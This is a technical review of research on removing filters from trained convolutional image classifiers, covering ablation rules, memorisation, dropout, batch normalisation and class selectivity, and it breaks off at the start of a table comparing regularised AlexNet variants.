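# Removing filters from trained convolutional networks: what breaks, and how dropout and other regularisers change it

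## Filters, ablation and accuracy curves

Convolutional neural networks are machine-learning models that classify images by passing them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of small learned detectors called filters, commonly between 64 and 512. After training, an experimenter can switch off some filters and measure how accurately the rest of the network classifies images. A network can often lose a large share of its filters with almost no change in accuracy, yet removing a few dozen well-chosen filters can reduce the same network's accuracy to chance. Engineers remove filters to make networks smaller and faster, while researchers, mostly between 2018 and 2021, removed them to find out how classification is divided among a trained network's filters and whether dropout and other training techniques change that division.

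### What a filter computes

A convolutional layer takes a stack of two-dimensional grids of numbers as input. For the first layer, these are the red, green and blue channels of the image, and for every later layer they are the outputs of the previous layer. A filter has one small square of weights, called a kernel, for each grid. At each position, the filter multiplies each kernel's weights by the grid values beneath them, sums the products across all the grids, and adds another learned number, called the bias. It uses the same weights at every position. The results form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the input resembles the pattern in the weights.

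Most networks next apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. For filter j, with bias b_j and kernels K_j,i reading input grids x_i, the output at position p is

y_j(p) = max(0, b_j + Σ_i Σ_q K_j,i(q) · x_i(p + q)),

where q runs over the cells of the kernel. Each filter makes one map, so a layer of 64 filters passes 64 maps on. Many papers call the filter and its map together a unit, a neuron or a channel.

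Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a map, and every filter in the next layer has a kernel for that map, so deleting one filter leaves each filter in the next layer with a kernel that has no input. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) trained VGG-16, a standard network with 13 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes. A first-layer filter in that network has three kernels of nine weights each, or 27 weights. Removing it also makes 64 kernels in the second layer useless, which is another 576 weights. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how the next layer uses the map and how every later layer uses the altered result.

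### Ablation and pruning

Ablation means fixing a filter's output so that it no longer depends on the image, while leaving all other trained weights unchanged. The word comes from neuroscience, where experimenters damage a region of brain tissue and observe which abilities suffer. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to image classifiers by analogy.

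Pruning permanently removes filters and is usually followed by fine-tuning, further training in which the remaining weights adapt to the removal. Li and colleagues could remove at least 60% of the filters from any one of VGG-16's 512-filter layers without affecting accuracy, and almost 90% if they retrained the network. In VGG-19, a deeper network of the same family trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, Meyes and colleagues disabled up to 80% of the filters in a single layer and recovered most of the lost accuracy within one episode of retraining. Accuracy after ablation measures how much the trained network relied on the removed filters, but after fine-tuning it measures what the remaining filters can learn to do.

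Ablation also differs from pruning in that it leaves the architecture unchanged, so it can silence any filter. Pruning is more constrained in residual networks, where shortcuts add a block's input to its output, map by map. The two sides of that addition must stay the same size, so Li and colleagues had to prune the shortcut along with the layer beside it.

### Ablation curves and the order of removal

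An ablation curve plots a network's accuracy against the number of filters removed, with filters ablated cumulatively and the network tested after each step. The curve starts at the accuracy of the intact network. Once every filter has a fixed output, the network gives the same answer for every image, so its accuracy equals that class's share of the test set. With ten equally common classes, this final accuracy is 10%. If one class is more common than the rest, it can be much higher, so a study needs to report the majority-class rate (the accuracy of always naming the most common class) alongside the curve, or plot balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, instead of plain accuracy.

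The order in which filters are removed determines what an accuracy curve measures. The simplest procedure produces no curve. It removes one filter, tests the network, and restores the filter before removing the next. The drop in performance, called the filter's leave-one-out score, measures how much the network depends on that filter while all the others are in place. Two filters that do the same job can each score zero, because the network can still use one when the other is removed. Meyes and colleagues saw a version of this in a small fully connected network (one without convolutions), where removing two units together did more harm than the two separate removals added up. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, preferred cumulative removal, in which units stay removed, because most single ablations in a network with many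 spare units change almost nothing and so give little to compare.

Removing filters at random measures the average damage to expect when filters are chosen without regard to their function. Any single random order may do more or less damage than average. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) repeated each experiment over ten random orders and reported the spread.

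Removing the highest-ranked filters first is an attempt to find the worst-case loss of accuracy. It requires an importance score, a number that ranks filters by how much the network seems to depend on them. Scores range from the sum of a filter's absolute weights to the Shapley value, which averages a filter's contribution over all orders in which filters could be added. A layer of 1,000 filters contains more than 10^41 sets of 20, too many to test, so the ranking may miss the most damaging set. A steep accuracy curve therefore proves that the network is at least that fragile, but a gentle one may only mean that the score was poor.

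Removing filters from the lowest-ranked up measures the network's spare capacity, meaning the number of filters it can do without. The accuracy curve gives a lower bound on that number, since a better ranking might allow more filters to be removed.

Li and colleagues tested three of these orders on VGG-16, ranking its filters by the sum of their absolute weights. Removing the smallest filters first reduced accuracy less than removing random ones in most layers, and in every layer once 90% of the filters were removed. Accuracy dropped quickly when they removed the largest first. A claim that a network "survives the loss of half its filters" is therefore incomplete without the order of removal.

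### Dropout and other training procedures

Many of the experiments compare networks that differ only in their regulariser. A regulariser is anything in training that constrains the solution, usually to improve accuracy on new images.

Dropout, which Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues described in 2014, sets each unit's output to zero with a fixed probability p during training, with a fresh random draw at every step. In the usual implementation, it also multiplies the remaining outputs by 1/(1 − p), which doubles them at p = 0.5, so that the expected signal to the next layer stays the same. At test time every unit is active and nothing is rescaled. Filter dropout applies the draw to whole feature maps. Ablation as defined above does not rescale the remaining outputs, so setting a random half of a layer's filters to zero halves, on average, the layer's contribution to each filter that takes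 input from it, whereas dropout at p = 0.5 keeps that average constant during training.

Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015, standardises each feature map during training. It subtracts the map's mean over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. At test time it uses averages stored during training. Meyes and colleagues silenced filters by setting their incoming weights and biases to zero, and their VGG-19 used batch normalisation. If the normalisation step stays in place, it turns a silenced filter's zero output into a constant that need not be zero, because it still subtracts the stored mean and adds the shift. Clamping the map after normalisation avoids this problem by setting the map's value directly.

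Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction of its size at each training step. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. An L1 penalty instead uses the sum of the absolute weights. It pushes large and small weights towards zero equally strongly, so it tends to make many of them exactly zero, whereas weight decay pushes less strongly as a weight shrinks.

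### Zero or mean

Zero ablation fixes a filter's output at zero, and mean ablation fixes it at the filter's average output over a set of images. Amjad and colleagues point out that fixing a unit's output at any constant is equivalent to deleting the unit and adjusting the biases of the units that receive its output. Zero ablation leaves those biases unchanged, while mean ablation adds the connecting weight times the average output to each one.

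A small example shows why either choice can be the better one. It uses one position in the feature maps of two filters, A and B, across four images. Filter A outputs zero on three images and a large value on the fourth. The ReLU that takes A as input computes max(0, 1 − A), so it outputs zero when A is large. Filter B is active on all four images, and the ReLU that takes it as input computes max(0, B + x − 4), where x is another filter's output and the −4 is a bias that offsets B's usual level.

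| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of A (mean 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A's reader, intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A fixed at zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A fixed at its mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of B (mean 5) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Other input x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B's reader, intact | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B fixed at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B fixed at its mean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

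The reader is wrong on one image when A is set to zero and on three when A is set to its mean, because A never produces its mean value, and that value happens to be enough to shut the reader off. For B, mean ablation does less damage than zero ablation. It keeps the reader close to its normal output, while zero ablation shuts the reader off completely and so also destroys the information in x, even though the filter that supplies x is left intact.

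Morcos and colleagues compared the two rules in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, taking the mean separately at each position of the map. Zero did significantly less damage, so they used it for all their other ablations. Filter A illustrates a possible reason. When a ReLU map is zero on most images, the next layer usually receives zero from it and rarely receives the mean. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) used the mean, computed over validation images. They argued that this stops information flowing through the filter while preserving the average signal from the layer, which matters for filters like B. Confusingly, they still write of "zeroing out" filters.

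Later work has not settled the choice between the two rules. Amjad and colleagues, using fully connected networks, could not in general reproduce the result of Morcos and colleagues. Which rule did more damage depended on the activation function, the regulariser, the order of removal and the layer. In ReLU networks trained with dropout on two sets of small greyscale images (handwritten digits and clothing), setting removed units to zero did less damage, and the difference was large in the second layer. Results with weight decay were mixed.

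Most of the more recent comparisons come from transformers, the architecture behind language models, where zero is regarded as worse than the mean. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero as the more aggressive rule and suggests this is because all components of a transformer write into one shared stream, so a missing contribution can disturb every later component that reads it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero for its main experiments, but acknowledges that the value is arbitrary and repeats the experiments with the mean. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes the most frequent value as an alternative to both, which for filter A would be zero. These papers don't overturn any measurement on convolutional networks, but they make it unsafe to assume that zero is generally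 milder.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation can do harm. It can delete information about the image, which is the effect an experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, when later layers treat the replacement value as evidence of something, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The mean is the best constant replacement if the rest of the network responds linearly to the component and the loss is squared error. ReLUs break the linearity condition, as filter A shows, so Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage. They tested GPT-2-small, an early language model, on completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation and 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation, so most of the damage measured by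 either standard method was spoofing. These figures come from one language model and one task, and the share may differ in an image classifier.

The number of filters that must be removed to ruin a network under zero ablation is not comparable with the number under mean ablation. Comparisons within one study that applies the same rule to all networks are safer, though dropout complicates even these. Li and Janson argue that a network trained with dropout learns to treat a zero as an absent component, so zero ablation of such a network measures the effect of deletion and little else. This fits what Amjad and colleagues found in their dropout-trained networks. A network trained without dropout has not been trained to handle zeros this way. If the dropout network has the flatter accuracy curve under zero ablation, the cause may therefore be that its filters are redundant, or simply that training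 has adapted it to zeros. Running both rules on both networks would help to separate these explanations.

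## Random removal in networks that memorise and networks that generalise

A network can label its training images perfectly either because it has learned patterns that also hold in new images or because it has stored an answer for each picture. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues argued that random ablation can distinguish the two cases, because a network that has memorised its training set loses accuracy sooner as filters are removed. They also claimed that dropout protects a network only up to the share of units it switches off during training, and that batch normalisation makes a network harder to damage.

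### Training on shuffled labels

Morcos and colleagues forced networks to memorise by shuffling the labels of a chosen share of the training images. Shuffling keeps the number of images in each class but breaks the link between image and label, so a network can only get a shuffled image right by storing something about that image. They trained three kinds of network: a multilayer perceptron or MLP (a network made only of fully connected layers) on the handwritten digits of MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet. All of them reached about 100% training accuracy, even on shuffled labels.

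They then set units to zero in random order. They removed units from every layer of the MLP, but removed filters from only the last three layers of the two convolutional networks, so the results don't cover filters near the input. They measured accuracy on the training images because a network trained on random labels would do no better than chance on new ones.

Morcos and colleagues expected memorising networks to be fragile because such networks have more to store. A network that has found a pattern can apply one rule to thousands of images. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so the network needs separate information about each image. Storing it uses more of the network's capacity, so more units affect the result and a unit removed at random is more likely to be one that matters. The argument assumes that memorising takes up a sizeable part of the network, as they acknowledge in a footnote.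 In a network large enough to store every label in a small fraction of its units, random removal would usually miss those units.

As predicted, in all three kinds of network, the curves fell sooner after training on shuffled labels than after training on true labels, though a larger share of shuffled labels did not always mean a faster fall. Because ablation tests one unit at a time and a network could also depend on combinations of units, Morcos and colleagues ran a second test on the MLP and the CIFAR-10 network. They added random noise to all units at once, in proportion to each unit's normal variation. The networks trained on shuffled labels were again more sensitive.

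*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports that a memorised example often depends on a small set of neurons, which may lie in several layers. Its training method, example-tied dropout, keeps some neurons permanently active and gives each training image a few extra neurons that are active only when that image is in the batch. Switching off the extra neurons after training cut accuracy on mislabelled images from 100% to 0.1% on MNIST and from 99% to 3% on CIFAR-10, with little effect on correctly labelled ones. The training procedure creates this separation, so the result does not show how an ordinary network is organised. But if each memorised image depends on its own few units, a network that has memorised thousands of images will have important units almost everywhere, which would produce the early fall in the ablation curves.

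### Predicting accuracy on new images

Shuffled labels are an extreme case, so Morcos and colleagues tested whether the same relationship holds among ordinary networks. They trained 200 networks of identical design on unaltered CIFAR-10. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate, which the researchers varied to get a wide range of test results. The five networks that generalised best withstood random ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

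Morcos and colleagues summarised each curve by the area under it, which is large when accuracy stays high as filters are removed. When they plotted this area against generalisation error, the 200 networks formed separate clusters, and robustness appeared to jump from one level to another. They suggested that the training procedure may have found a few distinct types of solution. Within the clusters, networks with larger areas also tended to have lower error, so the jump does not explain the whole relationship between robustness and generalisation.

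The paper's strongest correlation comes from a different set of 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The rank correlation between area under the ablation curve and test accuracy was 0.914, where 1 would mean identical orderings. In repeated random draws of 48 combinations, the one with the largest area had the best test accuracy 13% of the time and was among the best five 83% of the time. On average, its test accuracy was 1 percentage point below the best available. A network's ablation curve could therefore help to choose training settings without a separate set of labelled images. However, a poor learning rate can leave a network badly trained in every respect, which would lower both its area and its test accuracy. If this happened with some of the 96 combinations, it would have raised the correlation.

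During training, the area for an MLP on MNIST began to shrink when test loss diverged from training loss, the usual sign of overfitting. In a CIFAR-10 network, the rank correlation between the area and test loss over training was −0.728.

Within months, Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018) independently confirmed in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* that random ablation distinguishes networks trained on different shares of shuffled labels. They then trained 96 convolutional networks on true CIFAR-10 labels, varying the batch size, weight decay and optimisation algorithm. The area under the random-ablation curve had a correlation of −0.61 with generalisation error, so it accounted for a little over a third of the variance. The correlation was stronger, at −0.82, when they compressed the activations instead of deleting filters. They did this with non-negative matrix factorisation,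 which approximates a layer's outputs as sums of a few patterns with no negative values.

Collins and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, removing the main patterns from the layer's outputs and passing on only what was left. This time, performance fell most in the networks trained on true labels. The same happened when they removed principal components, the directions in which a layer's outputs vary most. A network that generalises can therefore be robust to random removal and still depend heavily on a few directions, which random removal is unlikely to eliminate. These directions are mixtures of many filters, so the experiment does not show that deleting the top-ranked filters would have the same effect. But it is evidence against the broader claim that networks which generalise rely less on any single direction.

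Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, ran a larger test, but removed individual weights rather than whole filters. For each of 324 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found the smallest fraction of weights they could keep without raising the training loss by more than 10%. They ranked the networks by this fraction and by generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Removing weights at random gave a τ of 0.584, so the rankings agreed on about 79% of pairs.

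Much of that agreement disappeared when the networks in a comparison differed in only one setting:

| Setting that varied | Kendall's τ for random removal | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| All settings | 0.58 | 79% |
| Dropout rate | 0.63 | 81% |
| Depth | 0.26 | 63% |
| Width | 0.07 | 54% |
| Data augmentation | 0.05 | 52% |
| Weight decay | 0.04 | 52% |

When networks differed in width, data augmentation or weight decay, robustness to random removal was barely better than chance at identifying the one that generalised better. It predicted generalisation well when only the dropout rate varied, but dropout trains a network to tolerate random deletions and also tends to improve generalisation, so the correlation may reflect a common cause. Kuhn and colleagues considered a direct causal link between their measure and generalisation somewhat unlikely. A measure that needs more computation,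 based on how far the training images lie from the boundaries between classes, reached a τ of 0.81 overall.

Smaller studies have also used random removal as an indicator of generalisation. *AL2* (2020), which proposes a training penalty on activations, measured the area under the ablation curve for eight networks and found it consistent with the paper's other measures of generalisation. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, switched off random units in a small MLP that was learning to add two numbers modulo 53. The network memorised its training examples first and learned the general rule much later. After about 1,000 rounds of training, when it had begun to solve new examples, even low rates of random removal reduced its accuracy on them. By 1,500 rounds, removing up to 20% of its units had almost no effect. This shows that the general rule became more robust as training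 continued. It cannot show that memorised answers are fragile, because the study measured accuracy on new examples, which was close to zero during memorisation with or without the missing units.

Researchers are still looking for a reliable predictor of generalisation. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, note that large-scale studies have found only weak correlations between many widely used measures and generalisation. Their experiments combine a measure of how sensitive the loss is to small weight changes with a measure of network complexity, and do not include filter ablation. Random filter removal detects heavy memorisation well, but the evidence that it can rank normally trained networks by generalisation is weaker and depends on how those networks differ.

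### How far dropout protects a network

Morcos and colleagues argued that dropout gives a network only limited protection against ablation, although both switch off random units. If a network stores an answer in one unit, it gets that answer wrong when dropout removes the unit during training. The network can avoid these errors by copying the information into other units. Once it has enough copies that at least one nearly always survives, another would hardly reduce the training loss, so training doesn't encourage it. The network then tolerates the dropout rate used in training but remains vulnerable when a larger fraction of its units is removed.

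If each piece of information is copied across k units of a large layer, removing a random fraction f of the units deletes every copy with a probability of about f^k. The table assumes that a network adds copies until dropout deletes all copies of a given piece in at most 1% of training steps.

| Training dropout rate | Copies needed | Information lost when 50% of units are removed | Information lost when 80% are removed |
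|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 25% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 13% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 6% | 41% |

On these assumptions, losses grow gradually, rather than starting abruptly, once the fraction of filters removed exceeds the dropout rate used in training. Higher dropout rates still give some extra protection. Real networks may not store information in separate pieces or identical copies.

Morcos and colleagues tested the argument on MLPs trained on MNIST with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using either true labels or completely shuffled ones. In these fully connected networks, dropout and ablation both act on single units. The experiment did not cover convolutional networks or filter dropout, but a later one examined filter dropout in SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network. With dropout, the MLPs needed more training to memorise the shuffled labels, and at higher dropout rates they ended with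 worse solutions.

Removing units up to the dropout rate used in training barely reduced training accuracy in either group. Beyond that rate, networks trained on shuffled labels soon started to lose accuracy, while those trained on true labels were much less sensitive, and about equally so at all three dropout rates. The claim that dropout protects a network only up to its training rate therefore fits the networks that memorised shuffled labels, but that rate was not a comparable limit for those that had learned real digits.

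Copying could explain the result, but the experiment does not establish this because it did not look for copies inside the networks. The comparison also did not include networks trained without dropout, so it does not show how much robustness dropout added in networks trained on true labels. Some of the accuracy lost at high removal rates could also come from the weaker total signal, since ablation does not rescale to compensate for missing filters as dropout does for dropped units.

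Convolutional networks develop something like copies of their filters. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept random subsets of units in the last hidden layer of wide networks and set the rest to zero. In a CIFAR-10 network whose last layer had 512 units, each the average of one filter's map, about 100 random units were enough to keep training accuracy close to 100%. In a network with 1,024 such units trained on CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes, about 200 were enough. Weighted sums of the units in such a subset could also reconstruct the whole layer's outputs almost perfectly, so most of the filters were redundant.

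This redundancy went far beyond what a network would need to tolerate a dropout rate of 0.1 to 0.3. It appeared only in networks that were trained with weight decay and fitted all their training images, which suggests that dropout is not the only way to produce it. Doimo and colleagues measured it only in the last hidden layer, and their method does not show whether earlier layers contain as many spare filters.

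### Batch normalisation and class selectivity

Morcos and colleagues found a more consistent benefit from batch normalisation. They trained four convolutional networks with it and four without it on CIFAR-10, then removed filters at random. The networks with batch normalisation kept substantially more of their accuracy throughout. This result applies more directly to image classifiers than the dropout test does, because it comes from removing whole filters from convolutional networks.

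To find out what batch normalisation had changed, they measured each filter's class selectivity. They averaged the filter's output over its whole map and then over all the test images of each class. The index compares the class with the highest average, μ_max, with the mean over all the other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A filter whose average activation is 3 on the class that activates it most and 1 on the others has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A filter with the same average for every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. A filter with a low score may still carry a little information about many classes.

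Many filters were highly selective in the networks without batch normalisation. Filters in the networks with it were substantially less selective but had higher mutual information, a measure of how much a filter's output reveals about the class in general. The filters in these more robust networks therefore seemed to carry information about many classes rather than specialise in one. However, robustness and selectivity changed together in the experiment, so it cannot show that lower selectivity caused the robustness.

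Morcos and colleagues also asked whether selective filters matter more than others within one network. They removed units one at a time from networks trained on true labels and compared each unit's selectivity with the rise in test loss. In the MNIST MLP, the rank correlation was only 0.095, and many highly selective units could be removed individually with hardly any effect. In the CIFAR-10 network, it was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less harm. Part of this correlation could come from comparing filters in different layers, since selectivity rises with depth and removals in early layers do more damage. When they analysed each layer separately, they still found a negative relationship in the early layers but none in the later ones. In the ImageNet network, selective filters were no more important than unselective ones.

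These are leave-one-out scores, so redundant units can look unimportant. Amjad and colleagues reproduced the result for single removals, but selectivity appeared beneficial when they removed units cumulatively. Overall loss can also hide changes within classes. According to the summary in Leavitt and Morcos's *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a selective unit can reduce accuracy on particular classes while gains on others leave overall accuracy almost unchanged.

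### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a filter it has learned to use. It cannot show whether the network needed selective filters in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore controlled selectivity during training. They subtracted α times the network's average selectivity from the usual classification loss:

loss = classification loss − α · (mean selectivity).

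Training minimises the loss, so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. They averaged the index within each layer and then across layers to prevent large layers from dominating. They left out the final layer, which has to be selective because its outputs are the classes. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

For ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty improved test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. The results for all three networks show how much selectivity each could lose:

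| Network and images | Reduction in mean selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | about 2 points higher |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant difference |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 2.5 | no effect |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 20 | about 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 5 | 0.5% lower |
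| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 10 | about 1% lower |

Rewarding selectivity had the opposite effect. Even the smallest reward Leavitt and Morcos tried significantly reduced ResNet18's accuracy, and a large one brought it down to about 25%. In ResNet20 the reward also left many units permanently at zero. These inactive units don't fully explain the damage, because accuracy still collapsed when Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with a modified ReLU that prevents them.

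The penalty might also lead a network to spread the same selectivity across combinations of units, where the index would not detect it. To check, the researchers searched each layer for the combinations with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew in all but the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In the other layers, then, the penalty had reduced selectivity rather than just moving it into combinations of units.

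These experiments show that the networks could classify well with much less selectivity than they normally develop. They do not settle why batch normalisation protects against ablation. Leavitt and Morcos measured the accuracy of intact networks, which does not show whether a network trained to be less selective also survives the loss of more filters.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50 through its training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the early and intermediate parts. Penalising selectivity from the start significantly harmed learning, but a penalty that began at epoch 5 made little difference. This qualifies the earlier result of Leavitt and Morcos,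 who had improved ResNet18 with a penalty that ran throughout training. The two studies used different networks and image sets, and neither explains the disagreement.

Ranadive and colleagues also removed filters cumulatively, most selective first, and compared the damage with random removal. In the early and intermediate parts of the network, random removal was more harmful at every stage of training, although losing the selective filters hurt more in the first epochs than later. In the last part, removing the most selective filters was more harmful throughout training. One explanation is that the final layers have to supply class-specific information for the network's decision. A filter's selectivity can therefore indicate its importance near the output but be misleading elsewhere.

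## One filter removed, class by class

A filter can have almost no effect on a network's average accuracy and still be essential for recognising one kind of image. Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba (2018) therefore measured how each removal affected every class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They used ResNet18 and AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They trained both on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of 1.6 million scene photographs in 365 classes, such as bedrooms and waterfalls. They then removed one filter at a time and tested the network on validation images, which were not used in training.

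In an AlexNet trained on Places, one filter in the last convolutional layer, conv5, responds most strongly to beds. When Zhou and colleagues removed it, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class supplies 1/365 of the validation images, so a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

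Other filters showed the same pattern. Removing one that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a filter that responds to trade signs on a white background lowered accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. A few classes improved slightly after each removal, but Zhou and colleagues found no meaningful connection between those classes and the filter.

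### Maximum class accuracy drop

To compare filters, Zhou and colleagues took the largest loss that each removal caused in any class. They called this the maximum class accuracy drop. For filter i it is

D_i = max over k of (a_k − a_k,−i),

where a_k is the intact network's accuracy on class k and a_k,−i is its accuracy on that class without filter i. Sorting a layer's filters by D_i gives a curve. If the curve is low and flat, no single filter is especially important to any class.

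In conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places, removing a single filter lowered the accuracy of one class by as much as 50 points. Removing any one of more than half of the layer's 256 filters lowered at least one class's accuracy by more than 10 points. Yet no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

The worst of hundreds of classes will always look worse than a typical class, because some class loses a few images by chance. Zhou and colleagues report 200 validation images per class for Places. If removing a filter with no special role changed the result on about 4 of those 200 images, with gains and losses equally likely, a typical class would have a net change of 1 percentage point, but the worst of the 365 classes would lose about 3. Chance variation of that size cannot explain drops of 10 to 50 points.

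Zhou and colleagues also removed conv5 filters greedily to find out how many a class depends on. At each step they removed the filter whose loss most reduced accuracy on the class, given the filters already gone. They did this for every class. On average, removing the first 5 filters lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 percentage points, and removing the first 10 lowered it by more than 40. Removing random filters had a negligible effect. Because average accuracy starts at about 50%, losing 10 well-chosen filters, or 4% of the layer, destroys most of the network's ability to recognise a class. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers measured every drop on validation images and mention no separate images for choosing the filters. Some of the choices may therefore have suited those images in particular.

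### What selectivity predicts

Morcos and colleagues found that a filter's class selectivity was a poor guide to the overall damage from removing it, and questioned whether studying highly selective filters reveals how a network works. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the finding for overall accuracy in the AlexNet trained on Places, where removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. But the more selective the filter, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class (the maximum class accuracy drop).

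Selectivity correlates positively with the overall accuracy drop and negatively with the maximum class accuracy drop. The paper's explanation makes sense only if its plots record a loss of accuracy as a negative change. On that reading, removing a more selective filter tends to do less damage to overall accuracy but more to the worst-affected class. If a drop were a positive number, as in the formula above, both correlations would mean the opposite of what the paper concludes.

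Two hypothetical filters show how both results can hold. Removing the first, which is highly selective, lowers accuracy on one class by 50 points and leaves the other 364 classes unchanged, so overall accuracy falls by 0.14 points. Removing the second, which is unselective, lowers accuracy on every class by 1 point, so overall accuracy also falls by 1 point. Selectivity can therefore predict the maximum class accuracy drop without predicting the drop in overall accuracy.

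This result is compatible with Leavitt and Morcos's later finding that networks can learn to classify well with much less selectivity. A trained network may depend on its selective filters even if different training could have produced an equally accurate network without them. The strength of the correlation is uncertain because the plots appear to pool filters from the whole network, so part of the relationship may again come from differences between layers.

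Zhou and colleagues compared selectivity with three other properties:

- The L1 norm is the sum of a filter's absolute weights. It predicted both overall damage and damage to the worst-affected class, which they suggest may explain why it works well as a pruning score.
- Class correlation measures how closely a filter's activation follows the network's predicted probability for a class. Like selectivity, it was strongly related to the maximum class accuracy drop.
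- Concept alignment measures how well the image regions that activate a filter overlap with a visual concept such as "bed" or "snow". Its relationship with the maximum drop was weaker, possibly because a filter that detects a common object contributes to many classes.

They also tested whether these properties predict which class is damaged most when a filter is removed. They trained simple classifiers on the conv5 filters of three AlexNets and tested them on the filters of two more. The classifiers predicted the most damaged class correctly for 38.7% of filters using concept alignment, 38.3% using class correlation and 38.1% using selectivity. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. The best and worst properties differ by only three of the 512 test filters, too few to show which predicts better. Leavitt and Morcos point out that the class damaged most is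 not always the one the filter responds to most strongly.

### Removing random directions

Perhaps removing anything from a layer would hurt some classes much more than others. Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing random mixtures of filters. At each position in the feature maps, the outputs of conv5 form a list of 256 numbers, y. Multiplying y by a random rotation matrix Q produces 256 new numbers, each a mixture of all the filters. Setting the i-th of these to zero and rotating back gives

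y′ = y − (q_i · y) q_i,

where q_i is the i-th row of Q. The result lacks one random direction and keeps everything else. If nothing is set to zero, rotating back restores y exactly, so the rotation itself does not affect accuracy. It also preserves the layer's total squared activation. Removing one random direction therefore deletes as much of that total, on average, as removing one filter.

In conv5 of AlexNet and in layer4, the last group of convolutional layers in ResNet18, removing a filter reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but that difference was tiny. This is good evidence that training concentrates information about particular classes in individual filters.

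A network can classify well even when its individual units match far fewer distinct visual concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes an earlier experiment that rotated the outputs of AlexNet's conv5 and counted the distinct visual concepts that individual units matched. A full random rotation reduced the number by 80%. When the researchers retrained the fully connected layers, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated outputs and 51.9% with the originals.

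Newer architectures may not favour individual filters in the same way. According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), rotation tended to increase the share of units that match a concept, both inside the residual blocks of ResNet-50 and in ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. These results concern how well units match concepts, not the damage from removing them, so they do not contradict the ablation test on ResNet18.

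### Effects of dropout and batch normalisation

Zhou and colleagues also trained two variants of their Places AlexNet to see whether regularisers change how much each class depends on single filters. The baseline used dropout only in the first two fully connected layers. One variant added batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers, and the other added 50% filter dropout to conv5.

| Addition to the baseline | Accuracy of the intact network | Maximum class accuracy drops |
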